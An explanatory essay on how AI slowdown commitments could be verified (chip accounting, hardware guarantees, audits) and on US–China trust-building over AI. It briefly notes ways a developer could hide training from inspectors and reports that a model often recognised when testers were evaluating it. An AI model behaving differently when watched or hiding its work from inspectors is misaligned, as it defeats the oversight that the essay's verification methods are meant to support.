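Large training runs need many advanced chips working together for weeks, so an inspector can look for secret training by accounting for the chips. The inspector first counts the chips a developer owns or rents, then checks the count against purchases and electricity use, and finally compares the chips' computing capacity with records of the work they did.

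Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could provide about 101 million chip-hours over six weeks. If its records show 90 million, about 11 million are unaccounted for. A training run that needed 50 million could not fit into that gap, but many small experiments could. The developer might also disguise a training run by recording it as work for customers, so the inspector would have to compare the records with customer traffic.

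The first stage is already partly possible, because suppliers disclose some of their sales. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus for a deal with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, which covers computing capacity in two groups of data centres until May 2029. Anthropic's larger arrangements with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger totals. This evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, but it measures capacity rather than use. A company that postpones a training run still pays for its chips and can use them for something else.

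Monitoring electricity use has a similar limitation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. This may be slightly overstated, since chips training a model together can cause distinctive swings in power demand. But an operator can smooth out the swings, and outsiders cannot tell from power readings what the model is learning.

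A bigger problem is that AI research can accelerate without unusual growth in computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain. An inspector who only counted chips would have missed the change that worries Amodei most.

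Compute accounting works much better for checking a promise not to begin a large training run than a promise to slow research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on claims that are easier to verify, such as where chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a model evaluation is authentic. Many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but physical access to data centres can often replace them.

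### Proof without disclosure

Inspectors can learn less from visiting a data centre than from visiting a nuclear plant. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a facility has enriched its uranium and use this to estimate how soon it could produce a weapon. A chip keeps no physical trace of what it calculated last month, and nobody can reliably predict how much a given amount of training will improve a model. Inspectors therefore cannot easily decide how often to visit a data centre.

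Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose building the checks into the hardware. In their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor monitors the data entering and leaving an AI chip. It blocks work that breaks the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size or one that continues without a required test. The checks happen on the chip, so the developer does not have to send its data to anyone. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the chip disables itself. Several parties would have to approve any change to the rules, so that no single party could secretly turn the system against the others.

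Simpler versions may be ready sooner. One would verify a chip's location, another would make the chip work only with a valid licence, and a third would prevent chips from being linked into large clusters. Ammann, who helped design the flexible version, considers it technically feasible, but nobody has yet built it at scale. Chips already in data centres would also need to be replaced or externally monitored, so the design could not verify a delay in the winter of 2026.

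A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than a trusted processor, to let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data involved. For example, a developer could prove that the model answering customers is the same one an auditor tested, without showing anyone the weights. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that these proofs still take so much computation for AI that they are limited to narrow uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that previous work on one major family of these proofs does not hide the model's architecture, which is one of the few things Anthropic withholds from METR.

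Such a proof is also poorly suited to verifying a delay, because it can establish only what one computer did. To show that it had not done the postponed work on any computer, the developer would have to account for all its chips, including any it had rented under another name.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested, but the case for combining weak methods is strong. If six independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 95 per cent of the time. The three that rely on people would detect it 78 per cent of the time on their own.

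### What inspection can give away

Each additional person or device with access to a model increases the risk that its weights or the methods behind it will leak. A leak could cost the developer money, and it might also help a less careful rival go faster.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company cut much of METR's November report because explaining exactly what drove the acceleration in AI development would give others a roadmap. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and describe where missing evidence mattered, but it warned in a statement, reposted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

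Some precautions would weaken verification in other ways. According to The Indian Express, the companies and evaluators have discussed having a developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, which might discourage staff from speaking to the evaluators. They have also discussed barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make conditional promises harder to check, because checking them is easier when the same assessor applies the same standard to every party.

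METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. METR now separates its team embedded at Anthropic from its other staff, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets, but the team can still publish a simple answer that METR's other teams and Anthropic's rivals can use.

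A simple answer may be enough to check a promise about timing. Competitors need to know only whether Anthropic began pretraining before January, and an evaluator can tell them in one sentence without describing how Anthropic trains its models. Openness and security are much harder to reconcile when the public wants to know why research is accelerating or whether a model is safe.

Relying on a short answer requires trust in the evaluator, and few organisations have earned it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion of Amodei's September plan, participants worried that METR had a near-monopoly on trust. If most developers depend on one nonprofit, a mistake or conflict of interest there would affect every commitment it checks. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation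 by companies.

### Following the rules and being safe

A developer can keep all its promises and still build a dangerous model. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests before release, but may not be able to confirm that the tests would have revealed a problem. For example, OpenAI's testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the model often recognised when they were testing it.

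Checking only that a promised report exists can miss weaknesses in its evidence, as METR's May review shows. Anthropic had produced the risk report it promised, with a section on the dangers of automated research. METR looked beyond the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

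Promises that depend on a model's capabilities require this kind of judgement too. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign that a model is "highly capable" is that automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

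The word "plausibly" supports her reading, since doubling is well within METR's range. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may exaggerate real improvement, and compared it with a period when progress may have been unusually slow. Informed readers could therefore disagree, from the same evidence, about whether the policy's stricter duties applied. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

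Even the 14-day wait involves some judgement, because it covers only models that advance the frontier, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Anthropic could remove that dispute by applying the wait to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The rule would cover some harmless models and might miss a dangerous one trained with less compute, but a rival could tell whether Anthropic had followed it.

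## Can first moves work between the United States and China?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither offered to slow down. Both governments had already responded badly to Amodei's first essay on pacing.

### Where the two governments stand

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and China's Foreign Ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) notes that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful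 AI chips or the equipment to make them.

Chinese state media focused on that request. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, said the essay's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. Another article in the tabloid, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), cited Chinese experts who thought the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both wanted to contain China. Anyone who believes this will see a hostile motive whether the United States slows down or races ahead.

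China Daily was more open to cooperation. It compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, but it also said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks held from 20 to 23 September. According to China's commerce ministry, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and held the first session during those talks. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing says AI. Both mention a channel for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due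 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the regional summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

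The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December.

### Parallel declarations on human control

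In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In this parallel declaration, each government stated the same limit on its own conduct, so neither had to go first. But a government has little reason to let software launch its nuclear weapons, whatever its intentions towards its rival, so the declaration is weak evidence that either government can be trusted. Officials on either side could still cite it against a later proposal to automate such decisions.

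After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding is broader than the 2024 declaration, but its status is less clear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's own account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

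Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials from both countries could discuss such scenarios without revealing how their own systems work.

### What changes when the rivals are states

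A government may fear that falling behind threatens its country's survival, a greater danger than the loss of business a company may face. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said Washington sought "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). China is unlikely to be reassured by a balance that favours the United States.

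Each government also has several AI companies to control. If Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google continued, American capabilities would keep advancing, so China would have little reason to treat the pause as national restraint. Yet Chinese observers may see one company's actions as government policy. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. To promise restraint for the whole country, the US government would need a way to make all American developers comply, and Congress has not passed a law that does this.

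Secrecy is also a bigger problem for states than for companies. Anthropic can give METR's staff desks and computers, but a defence ministry is unlikely to do the same for a rival's inspectors. Even if a country's civilian companies visibly paused, its rival could therefore still worry about a hidden military project.

Different parts of a government can also send contradictory signals. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day the presidents met and that China's commerce ministry had threatened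 countermeasures.

Chip controls can make restraint safer for the United States but more dangerous for China. In the earlier assurance game, a protected lead reduced the trust a side needed from two thirds to one half. If chip controls protect the US lead in this way but lower China's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −1, the trust China needs rises from two thirds to three quarters. The controls help only if China already trusts the United States that much, and they probably reduce that trust.

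Trade concessions are simpler to exchange than pauses in AI research. In September, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods at the same time. This is specific reciprocity in Keohane's sense. It is possible because customs officials can measure the value of goods in dollars, but the two sides have no comparable way to measure the value of a month's pause in AI research.

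Small unilateral steps in trade have had mixed results. On 24 November China extended for two months its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The tariffs covered several trading partners, so they were not necessarily a reply to China. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, noted that the extension roughly matched the end of the wider trade truce. China may have wanted to keep its bargaining options open as much as to make a gesture.

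### How a leading state could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* asks what the United States could do if it were about to build AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Patell and Guest suppose that such AI might give the country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. A rival that expected this might attack first. To prevent that, the United States would have to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

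Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, power shifts. A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country much richer and stronger. Second, intentions can change, because new leaders take office or present leaders want more once they can get it.

Some of the costly signals described earlier fail because of these obstacles. An aggressive state would willingly bear sunk or instalment costs to avoid being attacked, since it has even more to gain than a restrained state from reaching the advantage safely. Tying its hands works only if an aggressive government would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from domination. If that gain is 1,000 and the loss of reputation is 50, the promise is credible only if some other penalty exceeds 950. Reducible costs are more promising, because a state could deposit something valuable and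 recover it only by keeping its word.

The measures Patell and Guest assess include these:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | The rival can watch for changes in American aims | Assurances are cheap |
| Respect for sovereignty written into AI models' rules | Models would refuse to help attack another country | Refusals are unreliable and hard to verify |
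| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president would pay a higher political price for breaking the promise | Laws written for long wars may miss a quick strike by machines |
| American chips held in another country | The host could destroy them if the United States broke its word | The United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They could not be used for a first strike | The technology is speculative |

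Patell and Guest doubt that any one of the near-term measures would be enough on its own, but think several together might be. Some could also backfire. For example, new oversight rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

The task is easier if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose China puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States would then get one at 50 per cent, and the chance that it would use it against China at 40 per cent. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 10 per cent. If China would attack only when the danger exceeded 8 per cent, the United States would need to lower China's estimate of the chance of use only to 30 per cent, which brings the danger to 7.5 per cent. If China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it,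 that estimate would have to fall to 8 per cent.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game. They start from assumptions taken from people who favour racing, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that both states know this and care most about survival. They argue that a state which believed this should fear the race itself.

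China may not share the first assumption. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng argues that America is chasing a moment when machines surpass humans, while China concentrates on specialised systems with practical uses. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy, also writes in an introduction to the essay that China's leaders seem so far to favour adoption. A government with this view has less reason to attack American data centres, but less reason to give anything up for a treaty on superintelligence. China's priorities could change if American systems began to threaten its nuclear deterrent.

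The assumption about survival is doubtful too. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he values being ahead for its own sake. If a government prefers winning to mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma describes its situation better, and trusting its rival more will not make it hold back.

Katzke and Futerman's hope for verification looks weakest in 2026. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Arms inspections have worked best under those conditions. The most advanced American models now come from companies that sell them to ordinary customers and use them to develop the next ones, so an inspector would have to find the dangerous work inside a commercial business.

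The race could still become a trust dilemma if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. Xi's words in Shenzhen fit that view somewhat better than those of Trump, who called the technology "almost completely good", but neither leader has tested it by accepting a limit.

### Three ways to reach an agreement

American supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether to seek a limit before, during or after a pause.

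| Strategy | Best argument | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead and negotiate from strength | A wide lead limits the damage if China cheats | China sees containment and refuses to talk about limits |
| Offer a mutual, verified limit | Neither side has to stop alone | Both keep racing while they negotiate |
| Pause first, then negotiate | It shows China that the United States will accept a real loss | China continues and closes the gap |

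Amodei's plan is closest to the first, because it leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until last and denies China advanced chips in the meantime. A country with a lead can more safely risk being cheated. But a country that is behind may see any limit on AI as a way to keep it behind, much as Reagan saw Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

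Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed the second strategy in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, banned dangerous research and tracked AI chips to check compliance. Such a treaty can work like an assurance contract if it binds nobody until both countries have ratified it. If many more countries had to ratify, each could block the treaty, as nine states still do by not ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If only these two had to ratify, the treaty could start sooner, but companies might move their training to countries outside it.

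The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first. If the American lead were nine months, and American developers stopped for six months while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would shrink to three months. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers learn from American models and could slow down without new ones to study. A president would also need the power to stop every American developer, and Trump has shown no wish to stop any of them.

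A mutual limit seems the most practical of the three to prepare now, because officials can draft terms and test inspection methods before either country gives up anything. The current dialogue has not reached that stage, since its announced subjects are risks, benefits, testing and incidents. The Trump administration is trying to keep the US lead but is not yet using it to negotiate a slower pace.

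### Small steps and who has to notice them

George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that the two governments start building mutual trust through farm trade, which he considered much easier than AI or chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Farm trade might improve relations, but it would reveal little about how either country would behave with a powerful AI system.

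Chinese experts want Washington to begin with a harder step. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that the United States had to address the "negative factors" it had introduced, referring to measures such as the November chip rule. The administration regards those controls as protection, so it is unlikely to relax them as its first concession. Selling more of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that China can buy under licence, would not help much either, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

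Either government could take several smaller steps at little risk:

- **Report an incident the other side does not know about.** The staffs of Bessent and He Lifeng would have to notice, so both governments first need to name the people who will answer. The report would expose a weakness, which makes it more convincing than an alert about something already in the news.
- **Put the understanding on military AI in writing, with examples.** Defence planners have to notice this one. They already have a place to discuss it, since American and Chinese officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But progress may be slow. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents has been delayed by disagreements within the US administration.
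- **Share a safety test.** The test could measure whether a model tries to escape human control, without including methods for making models more capable. Technical experts would have to examine it and tell their governments whether it was serious.
- **Give notice of new chip rules and say what would end them.** China's commerce ministry would be the main audience. Early notice would let Chinese companies stockpile chips, so Washington might prefer to announce only the conditions for lifting a rule.

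The first three steps would be useful even if neither side trusted the other, because both want to avoid an accidental war and an AI system that nobody controls. An exploitative government might take them for the same reason, so a legally required waiting period for every American frontier developer would be stronger evidence of willingness to slow down. Even a 14-day wait would restrain the whole American industry, and Washington could repeal the requirement if China did not respond. It would work as a signal only if Chinese AI companies and intelligence agencies noticed it and had proof of when each model finished training, which outsiders cannot yet see.
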